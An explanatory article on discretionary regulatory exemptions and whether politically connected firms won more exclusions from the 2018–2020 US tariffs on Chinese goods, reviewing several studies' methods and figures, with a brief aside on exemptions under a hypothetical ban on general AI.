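# Political connections and who receives discretionary regulatory exemptions

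## What is a discretionary exemption, and why do rules have them?

A discretionary exemption is permission for a named party, product or facility to depart from a rule that otherwise applies. Officials decide whether to grant it case by case, using their judgement. Governments issue exemptions in almost every field they regulate, including trade, energy, medicine and aviation. An exemption can be worth a great deal to a firm, particularly while its rivals must still follow the rule, and people have long suspected that officials favour firms with political ties. Researchers have tested that suspicion in several programmes, with mixed results.

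Freezers sold in the United States, for example, must meet federal energy-efficiency standards. BSH Home Appliances planned to sell an upright model that defrosted itself and dispensed ice through the door, and it applied to the Department of Energy for an exception. According to the Department of Energy's *Decision and Order* (2012), the company argued that it would suffer a "gross inequity" if this product had to meet the standard. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. Subpart B*, an applicant must assert serious hardship, gross inequity or an unfair distribution of burdens, and the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals then considers the claim. The office granted BSH's application on 4 January 2012 without changing the standard itself.

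Words like "gross inequity" leave officials a lot of room. In September 1994 Pierce Oil, a company in Price, Utah, asked the same office to excuse it from a monthly report on petroleum sales, and the Department of Energy refused. In April 1999 Stacey Oil of Whitefish, Montana, asked to be excused from the same report, and the office agreed for a temporary period, according to the Department of Energy's *Application for Exception*. Stacey may have had the stronger case, but the two outcomes alone can't show whether it did. All research on favouritism faces this difficulty of telling whether officials treated similar cases differently or the cases themselves differed.

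The office also could not excuse firms from standards that Congress had set, only from the department's own rules. In one decision, it turned down a light-bulb company's request because the standard at issue copied Congress's text word for word (Department of Energy, 2018).

### The forms an exemption can take

These permissions have many names. In *Unrules*, a survey of US federal law, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) list waivers, exceptions, variances, licences and no-action letters, among others. They consider the label less important than the effect, which is to lift a duty from one party while everyone else remains bound by it. In practice, the permissions differ in who benefits, how long they last, and who decides.

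US tariff programmes call an exemption from a tariff an *exclusion*. When the United States put tariffs of up to 25% on Chinese imports in 2018, importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to exclude a product. According to *U.S.-China Trade* (2021), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), firms submitted requests during a public comment period, USTR reviewed them internally and then with other agencies, and it published its decisions. GAO found that USTR received about 53,000 requests and denied most of them, usually because the firm had not shown severe economic harm or had not shown that the product was available only from China. An exclusion covered a product description, so rivals that imported the same product benefited too. *USTR to weigh renewing previously extended Section 301 exclusions*, a note by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton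 Paisner, reports that USTR issued more than 2,200 one-year exclusions and extended 549 of them, and that all had expired by 18 April 2021.

A *waiver* lifts a duty, usually for a time, on grounds of hardship or public interest. After Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010, some employers' "mini-med" plans, which give part-time staff very basic health cover, could not meet the new insurance rules. The Department of Health and Human Services offered relief plan by plan to named organisations, whose competitors had to apply for themselves. It had granted 1,040 one-year waivers by early March 2011, according to *Government by Waiver* (Epstein, 2011), and the recipients included PepsiCo, Foot Locker and many local branches of the Teamsters union.

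A *regulatory sandbox* lets firms test a product for a limited time, under supervision and with relaxed rules. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known one in 2016, for financial products. The regulator chooses which firms take part, and the relaxed rules stop applying when the test ends.

A *class exemption* is open to everyone who meets a stated description. For instance, the Affordable Care Act requires employers to provide health insurance only if they have at least fifty full-time employees. An employer with forty-nine doesn't have to apply for an exemption or persuade an official to grant one, because Congress set the threshold in advance. The exemption lasts as long as the law does.

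The line between exempting a class and exempting a single beneficiary can be unclear. Coglianese and colleagues repeat an old example of a state law that exempted "all" cities with more than 165,000 and fewer than 166,000 inhabitants. Class exemptions can also result from influence. In 2005 Congress exempted hydraulic-fracturing fluids from the Safe Drinking Water Act, and Coglianese and colleagues attribute this exemption, known as the Halliburton loophole, to lobbying by natural-gas producers. But a class exemption does prevent officials from choosing among the firms that qualify.

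All of these differ from an official's decision not to act on a breach. Barron and Rakoff (2013), in *In Defense of Big Waiver*, point out that a firm that escapes prosecution has still broken the law and may be prosecuted later. A waiver makes the conduct lawful while the waiver lasts, so a firm can rely on it when building a factory or signing a contract.

Exemptions are a large part of regulation. In a computer-assisted analysis of US statutes and regulations, Coglianese and colleagues found roughly one word that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. They think the true share is substantially higher, because agencies rarely publish individual exemptions in the sources the researchers searched. This lack of published records also limits research on favouritism, since scholars can study only programmes that disclose who applied for exemptions and who received them.

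### Why rules need exceptions

The oldest argument for exemptions is that rules are general. Whoever writes a rule has ordinary cases in mind and cannot foresee all the others. Aristotle used the word "equity" for the remedy when a law fails because of its generality (Blackhawk, *Equity Outside the Courts*). *The FERC Adjustments Process* (1980), an article on how the US natural-gas regulator grants relief, applies the point to agencies, noting that generality makes rules attractive for setting policy but is also critics' main objection to them. In *Administrative Equity*, Aman (1982) brought Aristotle's term into administrative law by analyzing the exceptions that agencies, as opposed to judges, make to their own rules.

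The easiest exemptions to justify are those that do the public no harm. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has waived drone rules for operators who proposed another way of flying that was just as safe. Other exemptions are for emergencies that make compliance impossible through nobody's fault.

Exemptions can also keep a strict rule tolerable. Peter Schuck of Yale Law School, in *When the Exception Becomes the Rule* (1984), discussed the exceptions process as a "safety valve". Barron and Rakoff distinguish "little waiver", a limited power to handle the unusual case, from "big waiver", a power to set aside the central provisions of a statute. They defend big waiver by arguing that legislators who know an agency can correct their mistakes will pass a detailed scheme that they would otherwise reject, and that the scheme then gives everyone a baseline for judging what the agency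 does instead.

Schuck's own evidence shows how a safety valve can go wrong. During the 1970s the US government controlled oil prices, and an "entitlements" programme moved money from refiners with access to cheap price-controlled crude to refiners that bought on the open market. Some small refiners asked to be exempted from paying. *Dispensing Justice at DOE*, the Cato Institute's 1985 summary of the study, describes how the Office of Hearings and Appeals, which decades later decided the freezer case, developed semi-formal standards one application at a time. In Schuck's view, it was inconsistent both between companies and in its treatment of the same company over time. By helping many small refiners, it may also have reduced the pressure on Congress to settle a proper policy. The preferences drew little political attention, partly because no one had adopted them through formal rulemaking.

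The problem got worse in 1979, when Iranian oil supplies stopped. The department still allotted petrol to each filling station according to what the station had bought in the same month of 1972, and it relied on exceptions to correct for seven years of change. An exceptions process suits rare cases, but here the rule itself was the problem. The office's backlog grew from 926 cases in January to nearly 10,000 by September.

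### The case against

Relief for one firm can hurt its competitors. The same office helped Union Oil and Ashland Oil, which had relied heavily on the spot market and suffered badly in 1979. Competitors objected that the two had expanded too fast without securing supplies and should bear the consequences. They also complained that they had too little chance to contest the claims. Schuck wanted earlier notice to competitors and tighter limits on private contact between officials and applicants.

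Epstein, a law professor in the classical-liberal tradition, accepts that a complex society will always produce hard cases that call for exceptions, but he worries about how selective relief affects the relation between firms and the state. A regulator is a monopolist, since a firm cannot take its business to another one. The law developed a non-discrimination rule for private monopolies, such as the only inn in a town. In Epstein's account, this rule forces the provider to waive a condition for everybody or for nobody. The provider therefore cannot hurt its enemies without also hurting its friends, but a regulator that grants waivers case by case can.

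Discretionary exemptions also make firms dependent on officials' goodwill. Epstein observes that a drug company with several applications before the Food and Drug Administration takes a serious risk if it sues over one, because the agency can slow down the rest. Officials can also demand something in return for an exemption. A city may waive a low-rent housing requirement for a developer who agrees to pay for a school or a park. Black, in *Federalizing Education by Waiver?*, describes the same technique on a national scale. In 2011 the US Secretary of Education offered states waivers from the No Child Left Behind Act, the main federal schools law, if they adopted policies that had already stalled in Congress. Eighty percent of their schools faced serious sanctions under the Act, so the states had little choice.

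Epstein asks what happens to employers who lack the resources to work through the waiver process, or the connections to get a hearing in Washington, but he offers no data on favouritism. Philip Hamburger, writing in National Review (2011), wondered whether a family doctor could get the sort of relief that PepsiCo got. These are fair questions, but neither writer compares the employers who received waivers with those who applied and failed. A list of famous recipients proves little, because large employers with many part-time staff would probably appear on it even if waivers were granted impartially.

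Epstein's remedy is a smaller state, while Barron and Rakoff would keep the waiver power but constrain it. Unless Congress has provided otherwise, they want an agency to show, on present facts, that a waiver serves the statute's purposes better than the rule would, and they would not accept a change of administration as a reason. Their model is the waiver clause in No Child Left Behind, which lists ten kinds of requirement that the Secretary may not waive, caps each waiver at four years, and allows an extension only if the waiver has been effective. Black's account of how the Secretary used waivers under that Act casts some doubt on their praise. Most of their leading examples also involve states and school districts, which do not compete for customers as firms do, so their defence only partly addresses the worry about favoured companies.

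The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended similar safeguards for everyday use. Its *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) urges agencies to treat similarly situated parties alike, publish written reasons where practicable, and consider rewriting a rule once they have approved many similar waivers. These recommendations are not binding, and the law on waivers is often loose. Coglianese and colleagues note that the Federal Communications Commission may waive any of its regulations for "good cause", and that courts tend to examine decisions that grant relief less closely than those that impose new burdens.

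Epstein and his opponents therefore agree that officials need some power to make exceptions. They disagree about whether standards, stated reasons and time limits can keep officials from abusing that power, which is largely a factual question.

### Connections, size and merit

A *political connection* is a firm's tie to officeholders. Researchers usually measure it by campaign contributions, lobbying spending, the hiring of former officials, or personal links between executives and politicians. In the United States, contributions and lobbying spending are the easiest to count because campaigns and lobbyists must file public reports.

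*Favouritism* means that a connection raises an applicant's chance of approval above that of others with equally good cases. Studies generally look for it in the *approval rate*, the share of applications granted, and state differences in percentage points, so 15% against 10% is a gap of five points. Such a gap might reflect a *quid pro quo*, in which officials reward political support with favourable decisions. It might also arise more innocently, because lobbying is expensive and a firm that pays for it shows officials how much the decision matters to the firm. Economists call this *costly signalling*, and an official who responds to it may be finding the applicants with the most at stake.

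Firm size is distinct from political connections, but their effects are hard to separate in data because large firms also tend to lobby and donate more. A large company can do well without political connections because it has lawyers on staff and can spread the cost of an application over more sales. It may also file more applications, and so hold more exemptions than a small firm even at the same approval rate. Small firms do not always fare worse, however, as the refiners of the 1970s showed.

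The same issues would arise under a *general-AI ban*, a legal prohibition on building or deploying broadly capable AI systems but not narrow tools, if a regulator could release individual developers or systems from it through a *case-by-case exit*. An importer denied a tariff exclusion can still trade by paying the tariff, but a developer denied an exit would be shut out of the market altogether, and one granted an exit might have the market nearly to itself. The successful developer would also be running the kind of system the ban was meant to stop, so it would matter a great deal whether the regulator had chosen that developer for its precautions or for its connections.

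## How can a study tell favouritism from merit?

A direct test of favouritism would send officials the same application twice, once in the name of a well-connected firm and once in the name of a firm with no ties. If the answers differed consistently over many pairs, the connection would be the reason. Researchers who study real exemptions usually have only past decisions, in which connected firms asked for different things than unconnected firms did, in different words and often at different times.

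Axios' *Trump's puzzling tariff exclusion process* (2019) reported some evidence that larger corporations and companies with powerful political ties were more successful in getting exclusions from the tariffs on Chinese goods. That could be true even if officials had never looked at the applicants' names.

### Why connected firms may win anyway

Firms tend to lobby when they have a lot to lose. A manufacturer that can buy a part only in China has more reason to hire a lobbyist than one that could switch to a supplier in Vietnam. It also has a better case for an exemption, because USTR, the trade office that decided the requests, considered whether a product was available elsewhere. Lobbying would therefore be correlated with success even if it had no effect. Researchers call this a *selection problem*. The firms that lobby are not a random sample, so comparing them with other firms mixes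 the effect of lobbying with the effect of whatever led them to lobby.

Connected firms may also write better applications. Yan (2025), in *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process*, lists five things that USTR expected applicants to show. Two were severe economic harm and a lack of other sources, which most refused applicants had failed to show. The other three were that the product was not strategically linked to Made in China 2025, the Chinese government's plan for high-tech industry; that the exclusion would not undermine the purpose of the tariffs; and that customs officers could tell the product apart from others. USTR gave these criteria no fixed weights, so a researcher can't simply calculate which applications deserved to succeed.

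There was no formal appeal, so a firm had one chance to make its case. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined applicants' notes on some of the forms and found that many firms had misunderstood the question about Made in China 2025 or did not know what the plan was. A company with a trade lawyer would be less likely to make that mistake. If it then beat a rival whose facts were just as strong, the rival could reasonably feel wronged, but the official would not necessarily have favoured anyone.

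Firms also decide whether and when to apply. A firm whose lobbyist warns it off hopeless requests will have a high approval rate without any favours. A firm with lawyers on salary may file weak requests because they cost it little, and its low approval rate could then hide real favouritism. Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg (2024), in *Section 301 and politics*, therefore considered both which firms chose to apply and how legitimate their requests were when they looked for political influence on these exclusions. (Section 301 is the part of the Trade Act of 1974 that authorised the tariffs.)

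### How size helps

A firm can be much more likely to win an exclusion simply because it files more requests. The publicly traded companies that Fotak and colleagues studied filed about 19 requests each on average. USTR approved about 13% of all requests, and at that rate a firm with 19 would expect two or three exclusions. If the decisions were independent, it would have roughly a 93% chance of winning at least one, compared with 13% for a firm that filed a single request. Axios reported that Apple filed 15 requests for parts of the Mac Pro alone.

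Large firms can also afford to submit stronger applications. *Exclusions for Sale?* (Xie, 2025) summarises a study of the tariff exclusions by the economists Davin Chor, Matthew Grant and Bingjing Li. They found higher approval rates for requests that were filed by a representative or accompanied by a supportive comment letter. Neither requires a political connection, but a small importer may lack the money or contacts for them.

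Officials may prefer a large firm to a small one with an equally good application. This preference need not be political, since an official who wants to protect jobs might choose the larger employer and count the jobs as part of the merits. The remedy depends on why large firms have an advantage. Simpler forms would help small firms that apply badly, but would not stop officials from preferring large employers.

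### A worked example

Yan's figures show how much a raw gap can shrink. The United States imposed the tariffs in four tranches, each covering a different list of products. Yan matched the exclusion requests in each tranche to public records of lobbying on the tariffs. Across all four tranches, USTR approved 22.4% of the requests from firms that lobbied.

Yan's table does not give the other firms' approval rate, but it can be derived from the overall rate, which is the average of the two groups' rates weighted by their shares of requests. Lobbying firms filed 9.17% of the requests, and USTR approved 22.38% of theirs and 12.90% of all requests. So 12.90 = (0.0917 × 22.38) + (0.9083 × the other firms' rate), which makes the other firms' rate about 11.9% and the gap 10.4 points. Yan's text gives their rate as roughly 9%, which doesn't fit the table. The last two columns of the table below are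 derived the same way for each tranche, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Tranche | Requests | Approval rate, lobbying firms | Approval rate, other firms | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,813 | 33.1% | 32.8% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2,869 | 62.8% | 33.5% | 29.2 |
| 3 | 30,283 | 14.1% | 4.2% | 9.9 |
| 4 | 8,780 | 10.3% | 6.2% | 4.1 |
| All | 52,745 | 22.4% | 11.9% | 10.4 |

USTR approved a far larger share of requests in the first two tranches than in the last two. Lobbying firms filed about 36% of their requests in the first two tranches, while other firms filed about 25% of theirs, so part of the overall gap in approval rates reflects which tranche a request fell into. Averaging the gaps in the four tranches, weighted by the number of requests lobbying firms filed in each (about 1,361, 384, 2,256 and 837), removes that part and leaves 7.8 points, about three-quarters of the raw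 gap. Weighting by all requests instead gives 8.0. The decimals are approximate because the tranche rows give an overall approval rate of 12.7%, slightly below the 12.9% that Yan reports.

The gap also varies between tranches. In the first, lobbying firms did hardly any better than the rest. The second had only 8% of their requests but accounts for about 30% of the adjusted gap, which falls to 5.9 points without it. A few companies may have a large effect on the result. Yan counts 203 corporate groups that lobbied, and one of them filed 655 of their 4,839 requests. If officials treated all of one company's requests alike, those 655 decisions would provide little more evidence than a single decision.

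Yan then adjusted for other factors besides the tranche, including the year, the industry, how far US buyers depended on China for the product and how many requests covered the same product code. The estimated gap fell to 5.0 points. Yan's standard error, which allows for companies that filed many requests, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 9.7 points. So firms that lobbied probably did better than similar firms that did not, but the size of the advantage is quite uncertain, and these adjustments cannot show whether it came from favouritism.

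### Getting closer to a fair comparison

Comparing requests only within a tranche is a simple form of *control*. Researchers use regression, a statistical method, to estimate the effect of one factor while holding many others constant. *Fixed effects* are controls for whole groups. With a fixed effect for each industry, for example, researchers essentially compare a firm only with others in its own industry.

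Fotak and colleagues controlled for firms' assets, profitability and investment, and for whether applicants had said that substitutes were available outside China. They added fixed effects for tranche, industry and product type, but the product types were broad, with one covering pumps, printing presses and laptops. Controls also account only for measured differences, and researchers rarely have a good measure of how convincing a firm's evidence was. Controls can also hide favouritism. If a friendly official tells a connected firm how to word its request, a researcher who controls for the wording will miss the favour.

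*Matching* compares like with like more directly. Researchers pair each connected applicant with an unconnected one of similar size in the same industry and tranche, and discard applicants that have no counterpart. This avoids relying on a regression formula to compare firms that have little in common. But researchers still cannot match on anything unmeasured, and the largest companies may have no unconnected counterpart.

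Another approach is to measure connections before the rule existed. A firm that lobbied in 2018 may have done so because the tariffs hit it hard, but that cannot explain a donation from 2016 unless the firm saw the tariffs coming. Fotak and colleagues therefore used contributions and lobbying from the 2016 election cycle. In an online appendix to *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2024), they used share prices to check whether the tariffs were a surprise. When the government announced the third tranche, shares in manufacturers fell by about 2.5% relative to other firms over eleven days, which suggests that investors had not fully expected it. Shares did not fall in this way around the first announcement, which the researchers attributed to the smaller value of the goods. That leaves some doubt about whether the first tranche was a surprise, and by Yan's figures it produced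 just over half of all approvals. Measuring connections early also doesn't remove the effect of lasting differences between firms, since a company that has depended on Chinese parts for twenty years may have cultivated politicians for just as long.

In a *placebo test*, researchers look for an effect where there should be none. Chor, Grant and Li checked whether lobbying on issues other than trade predicted success in getting exclusions. If lobbying firms won because they were better run, this unrelated lobbying should have predicted success too. It had no discernible effect, according to Xie, and trade lobbying mattered only after the government had announced the tariffs. This makes general competence a less likely explanation, although firms that lobbied on trade after the announcement may still have been those the tariffs hurt most. Fotak and colleagues ran a related check by applying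 their model to the separate steel and aluminium tariffs, where contributions did not predict approval.

The most intuitive design compares firms that made the same request and got different answers. In the appendix, Fotak and colleagues kept only the product codes under which several firms had applied and USTR had decided differently, and the decisions were still linked to political contributions. But the products may have differed, because USTR could define a product by its dimensions, weight or material, so one ten-digit code could cover several products. Exclusions also applied to products rather than firms, so a firm that was refused would still have benefited if a rival had won an exclusion for an identical item. Many of the differing decisions were therefore probably about different goods.

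### Three explanations and what they predict

If connected firms still do better after all this, one possible explanation is *quid pro quo*. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) recounts that early economic models treated lobbying as an exchange in which agencies protected industries in return for political support.

Later work gave more weight to what officials learn from lobbying. A lobbyist may supply facts that the application lacked, such as test results showing that a substitute part fails. The spending can also be informative in itself, which is the idea behind *costly signalling*. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) models how Congress suspends tariffs, with firms influencing legislators both through what they tell them and through what they spend on lobbying.

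Yan's model shows how signalling could work with exclusions. A firm knows better than USTR how much harm a tariff will do to it. It lobbies if B × (P₁ − P₀) is at least c, where B is the value of the exclusion to the firm, P₁ and P₀ are its chances of approval with and without lobbying, and c is the cost of lobbying. Suppose that lobbying costs $40,000 and raises the chance of approval by five percentage points. A firm that would save $1 million from an exclusion lobbies because its expected gain is $50,000, while a firm that would save $500,000 does not, because its expected gain is only $25,000. Officials can then infer that the firms that lobby have more at stake, and they will approve more of those requests without favouring anyone.

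This relies on the model's strong assumptions that the exclusions worth most to firms are also the ones the government most wants to grant, and that every firm faces the same cost of lobbying. In practice, a company with a permanent Washington office can lobby on one more issue at little extra cost, so its lobbying is weaker evidence of how much it has at stake. A small firm with a strong case may be unable to afford a lobbyist, and officials may wrongly take its silence as a sign that it has little to lose.

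The explanations lead to different expectations about what researchers should find:

| Evidence | Quid pro quo | Costly signalling | Information supplied to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier contributions to the losing party | Lower approval if officials punish opponents | No effect | No effect, or a small gain from access |
| Lobbying on unrelated issues | May help by building goodwill | No effect | No effect |
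| Reasons for denial | No particular pattern | Fewer denials for lack of severe harm | Fewer denials for missing evidence of any kind |
| Review time | Shorter or unchanged | No clear prediction | Longer, because officials have more to read |

Donations to the losing party are especially useful for telling favouritism from merit, because a 2016 donation to a Democrat is unlikely to make a firm's evidence about Chinese suppliers less convincing in 2018. Fotak and colleagues found that firms that made such donations were less likely to win exemptions under a Republican administration, and concluded that officials were rewarding friends and punishing opponents. The main alternative explanation is that firms that give to Democrats differ in some other way, perhaps in their industry or location. The researchers tested several such possibilities.

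The other evidence is more ambiguous. Chor, Grant and Li found that USTR took longer over requests from firms that lobbied, and was less likely to cite missing evidence when it refused them. Both findings fit the information view, but an official looking for a reason to say yes to a favoured firm might also take longer. The placebo result on unrelated lobbying does not rule out a quid pro quo either, because a firm could strike a bargain over tariffs alone.

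Both groups of researchers could be right. Lobbying may have worked mainly by informing officials while campaign contributions worked as a quid pro quo, and a firm that did both could have benefited in both ways.

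## Who won exclusions from the US tariffs on Chinese goods?

Between 2018 and 2020, firms and trade associations filed 52,746 requests for exclusions from the tariffs on Chinese goods. USTR granted 6,817 of them, or 12.9%. Several teams of researchers have compared successful and unsuccessful applicants, and most found that politically active firms did better. They disagree about how much better, and about whether officials were returning favours or responding to firms that had shown how badly the tariffs hurt them.

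The US imposed the tariffs in four tranches. According to Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, they eventually covered about $375 billion of imports, at 25% in the first three tranches and 7.5% in the fourth. The Trade Act did not require USTR to offer exclusions, but the agency created a process for them after importers objected at public hearings. A firm filed a separate request for each product, giving the product's ten-digit customs code and a description, and answering questions such as whether it could buy the product elsewhere. Other companies could post comments for or against. USTR then decided each request individually, with no formal appeal. An exclusion ran for one year and applied retroactively from the day the tariff began.

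USTR's average approval rate fell from 35% in the first two tranches to 5% in the third and 7% in the fourth, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Tariff Exclusions on U.S. Imports from China* (2022). That drop is larger than most of the differences researchers have linked to politics.

The agency also kept poor records of its reasoning. GAO found that it had not fully documented its procedures. According to a note on the audit by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reviewers had no written guidance on how to treat several requests from one company and handled them inconsistently. One case file contained nothing to explain the final decision. Such gaps leave room for favours, but they would also often lead to similar requests getting different answers for no reason.

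Politicians pressed the agency on behalf of particular companies. Fotak and colleagues list press reports of such efforts, including those by Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, for Electrolux; Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, for the bedding company BedJet; and Senator Patty Murray, also a Democrat, for importers of empty coffee pods. They also mention Meco, a Tennessee maker of grills and furniture, which spent $40,000 lobbying USTR and won several exclusions.

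### An exclusion covered a product

Exclusions applied to products, not firms, so an official could not easily reward a donor without also helping its rivals. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that importers could use the exclusions still in force in 2025 even if they had never filed a request. Punishing an opponent was just as hard if another company had asked for the same product to be excluded. The Council on Foreign Relations cites GAO's count of 4,485 product categories among the requests, an average of nearly twelve requests per category, so such overlap was a real possibility.

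How much rivals gained from an exclusion depended on how narrowly USTR described the excluded product. Chor, Grant and Li measured the share of imports excluded from the tariff under each customs code with at least one successful request. Xie reports that the codes fell into two clusters, one with almost no imports excluded and one with almost all of them excluded. An exclusion that covered nearly all imports under a code worked much like a class exemption, and it hardly mattered who had applied, but a very narrow one may have fitted only one company's product.

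Approval rates show which firms' requests succeeded, but an exclusion benefited any firm that imported the product. A connected firm with a high approval rate may have gained little over its competitors, and an unconnected firm may not have applied because it expected a larger rival to win an exclusion that would cover them both. A gap in approval rates is therefore evidence about how officials made decisions, but only weak evidence about which firms gained an advantage.

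### Campaign contributions

The best evidence of party favouritism comes from Fotak and colleagues, who studied only publicly traded companies and their subsidiaries. These companies filed 7,015 requests with complete data, about 13% of all requests, and USTR approved 1,022 of the 7,015 (14.6%). They averaged about 19 requests each, so the sample contains roughly 360 firms. About a third had a political action committee (PAC), a company-sponsored fund that collects money from managers, employees and shareholders to give to candidates. The findings on contributions therefore depend on about 120 firms.

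The researchers estimated how a request's chance of approval varied with the firm's contributions to each party and its lobbying spending, all from the 2016 election cycle and divided by the firm's assets. They report results per *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely firms differ. A one-standard-deviation increase in contributions to Republicans, who held the presidency when USTR made its decisions, raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points. The same increase in contributions to Democrats lowered the chance by 3.40 points, and the same increase in lobbying spending raised it by 2.15 points.

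The sums were small. For a firm with assets of $7.3 billion, which Fotak and colleagues give as typical, one standard deviation is about $44,000 in contributions to Republicans, $13,000 in contributions to Democrats and $75,000 in lobbying. A dollar given to Democrats was therefore associated with a drop in the chance of approval about three times as large as the rise associated with a dollar given to Republicans. Most donors gave far more to Republicans, and for the average firm that gave to both parties the gain outweighed the loss. Counting all three kinds of spending, the researchers estimate that USTR would have approved 928 requests if politics had played no part, 94 fewer than the 1,022 it did approve. The 94 is a net figure, equal to the requests that won because of contributions minus those that lost because of them.

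Several checks support the finding. Among firms that gave at least two-thirds of their money to one party, the estimated effects were roughly twice as large. The results for both parties also held when the researchers left out states with two Republican senators since 2000, left out the industries that give most to Republicans, or compared firms only with others in the same state.

Other checks are less reassuring. About three-quarters of the requests from donors came from firms that had given to both parties, so the researchers had to separate the effects of two closely related sets of contributions. When Fotak and colleagues included one party's contributions at a time, in their appendix, the estimated penalty for Democratic contributions fell by more than half, and it was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for USTR's criteria. A reasonable explanation is that most firms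 that gave to Democrats also gave to Republicans and so received the reward along with the penalty. But the penalty is clear only when the statistical model includes contributions to both parties.

Dividing contributions by assets also matters, because it makes $10,000 from a small company count for more than $10,000 from a large one. The researchers did this so that firm size would not drive their results, but a campaign can spend $10,000 equally well whoever gives it, and a politician keeping track of donations would presumably count dollars. When the researchers used logged dollars instead, the effects for both parties kept their direction but were significant only at the 10% level, while lobbying became the strongest political predictor. The margins of error may also be too narrow, because they are corrected for similarities within each tranche, and such corrections are unreliable with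 only four tranches.

### Other ties to the administration

Fotak and colleagues also looked for more direct links. Firms were more likely to win approval if they had hired lobbyists who worked in the Trump administration before or afterwards, even after accounting for how much the firms spent on lobbying. Having a former federal official on the board made no clear difference. Top executives' personal donations to Republicans were associated with a higher chance of approval, but their donations to Democrats had no measurable effect.

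The researchers also found no sign that gifts to President Trump's inaugural committee helped. They tried several versions of the test, and some gave a negative estimate. This counts against the quid pro quo explanation, since a gift to the president's inauguration is about as visible a show of support as a company can make. Perhaps too few of the firms gave for an effect to show up, but officials who kept track of PAC contributions would probably have noticed these gifts too.

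The evidence on influential senators is also mixed. A dollar given to a senator had a larger estimated effect, positive or negative, than a dollar given to politicians in general. Contributions to Republicans on the Finance Committee, which oversees trade policy, had no statistically clear effect, while contributions to Democrats on it lowered the chance of approval. In the Senate leadership, contributions to Republicans clearly raised the chance of approval, while contributions to Democrats did not clearly lower it. If senators were pressing USTR on behalf of their donors, it is hard to see why the results would vary in this way.

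The result for lobbying is less certain than the result for contributions. When the researchers compared firms only within the same state, the estimated effect of lobbying did not shrink, but the margin of error grew enough to include zero. The estimate was also not statistically significant in a simpler linear model. These tests leave the size of the effect uncertain, but they do not show that lobbying had no effect.

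### Did the stated criteria matter?

Swenson (2025), in *The Effects of U.S. Trade War Tariff Exemptions on U.S. Trade*, used detailed trade data and found that approvals were consistent with USTR's criteria, which sought to limit exclusions for products that firms could get in the United States or third countries. Fotak and colleagues found the same tendency in the application forms, where firms that reported substitutes outside China were 3.3 percentage points less likely to win approval. This is similar in size to the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in contributions to Democrats, which reflects poorly on the process if both estimates are right. Firms answered the question about substitutes themselves and had an incentive to say no, so the estimate based on their answers probably understates how much the criterion mattered.

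One of the article's results on the criteria conflicts with its own data. Fotak and colleagues estimate that a product on the Made in China 2025 list was 67 percentage points less likely to win an exclusion, and they explain that USTR virtually never approved such products. But in their table of averages, these products make up 62% of approved requests and only 35% of rejected ones, which implies approval rates of roughly 23% for listed products and 9% for the rest. Listed products could have had a higher approval rate overall and still have faced a penalty within each tranche if they were concentrated in the early tranches, where a larger share of requests was approved, but "virtually never approved" cannot be correct. The linear model in the appendix gives a more plausible penalty of 12 points. The estimates for contributions change little when the researchers leave out all the criteria,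 so the main finding does not depend on this mistake.

### What an exclusion was worth

Fotak and colleagues also used share prices to estimate the value of an exclusion. In the five days around an approval, the applicant's shares rose by about 0.5% more than the market and other standard factors would predict. For the median firm in the sample, worth about $10 billion, that is a gain of $51 million. They multiply this by 1,022 approvals and report a total of $57 billion, but the product is about $52 billion. A total of $57 billion would require nearly $56 million per approval, close to what the slightly higher return of 0.55% quoted in the article's introduction would give.

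Even the corrected total is probably much too high. Chor, Grant and Li estimate that all the exclusions together saved importers about $12.6 billion a year in tariffs. USTR issued about 2,200 exclusions, so each saved less than $6 million a year on average, shared among all the importers of the product. Listed companies may have won the most valuable exclusions, and investors may have expected USTR to renew them, but both effects would have to be large to explain the gap between $6 million and $51 million. The estimated share-price gain also depends heavily on the days chosen. Over the three days centred on the announcement, it averaged only 0.02%. If a company won several exclusions at once, multiplying by the number of approvals counts the same rise in its share price several times.

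The share prices may be better evidence of what investors expected. If investors thought that USTR favoured Republican donors, they would have been less surprised by an approval for such a firm than by one for a firm that leaned towards Democrats. Among firms that had made contributions, shares in those that leaned more to Democrats rose by 2.2% after an approval, and shares in those that leaned more to Republicans fell by 0.8%. Fotak and colleagues conclude that investors saw the favouritism and priced it in. However, the test compares only 85 approvals with 169. A 2.2% rise would also add $220 million to the value of a $10 billion company, so other news probably moved some of these shares. The equivalent test on rejected requests was inconclusive.

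### Lobbying on the tariffs

Eldes and colleagues recorded which applicants had lobbied on these particular tariffs, rather than using each firm's total lobbying spending in 2016. To do this, they searched US lobbying disclosures from 2018 to 2020 and read the likely matches by hand. They also used the full set of requests, including those from private companies, which made up a large majority of applicants.

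Firms that lobbied on the tariffs were 10 to 16 percentage points more likely to win approval, depending on which factors the researchers controlled for, such as contributions to each party, other lobbying on trade, answers on the application form, firm size, industry, and the politics of the firm's home state. Matching lobbying firms with similar firms that did not lobby gave estimates mostly between 11 and 17 points. The advantage remained when the researchers weighted every firm equally, regardless of how many requests it filed, so a few heavy filers don't explain it. The exception was the second tranche, where the estimate turned negative once the researchers controlled for industry and trade flows. That tranche had the largest raw gap in Yan's figures, 29 points, so industry may account for much of that gap.

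The effect of lobbying differed greatly by firm size. In a sample limited to producers of goods, lobbying raised a small firm's chance of approval by about 4 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It raised a large firm's chance by 40 points and a very large firm's by 45. When service companies were included, the gains were 39 points for large firms and 30 for very large firms. These estimates can't describe lobbying firms in general. Yan found that USTR approved 22.4% of all requests from firms that lobbied, so a gain of 45 points could have applied to at most half of those requests.

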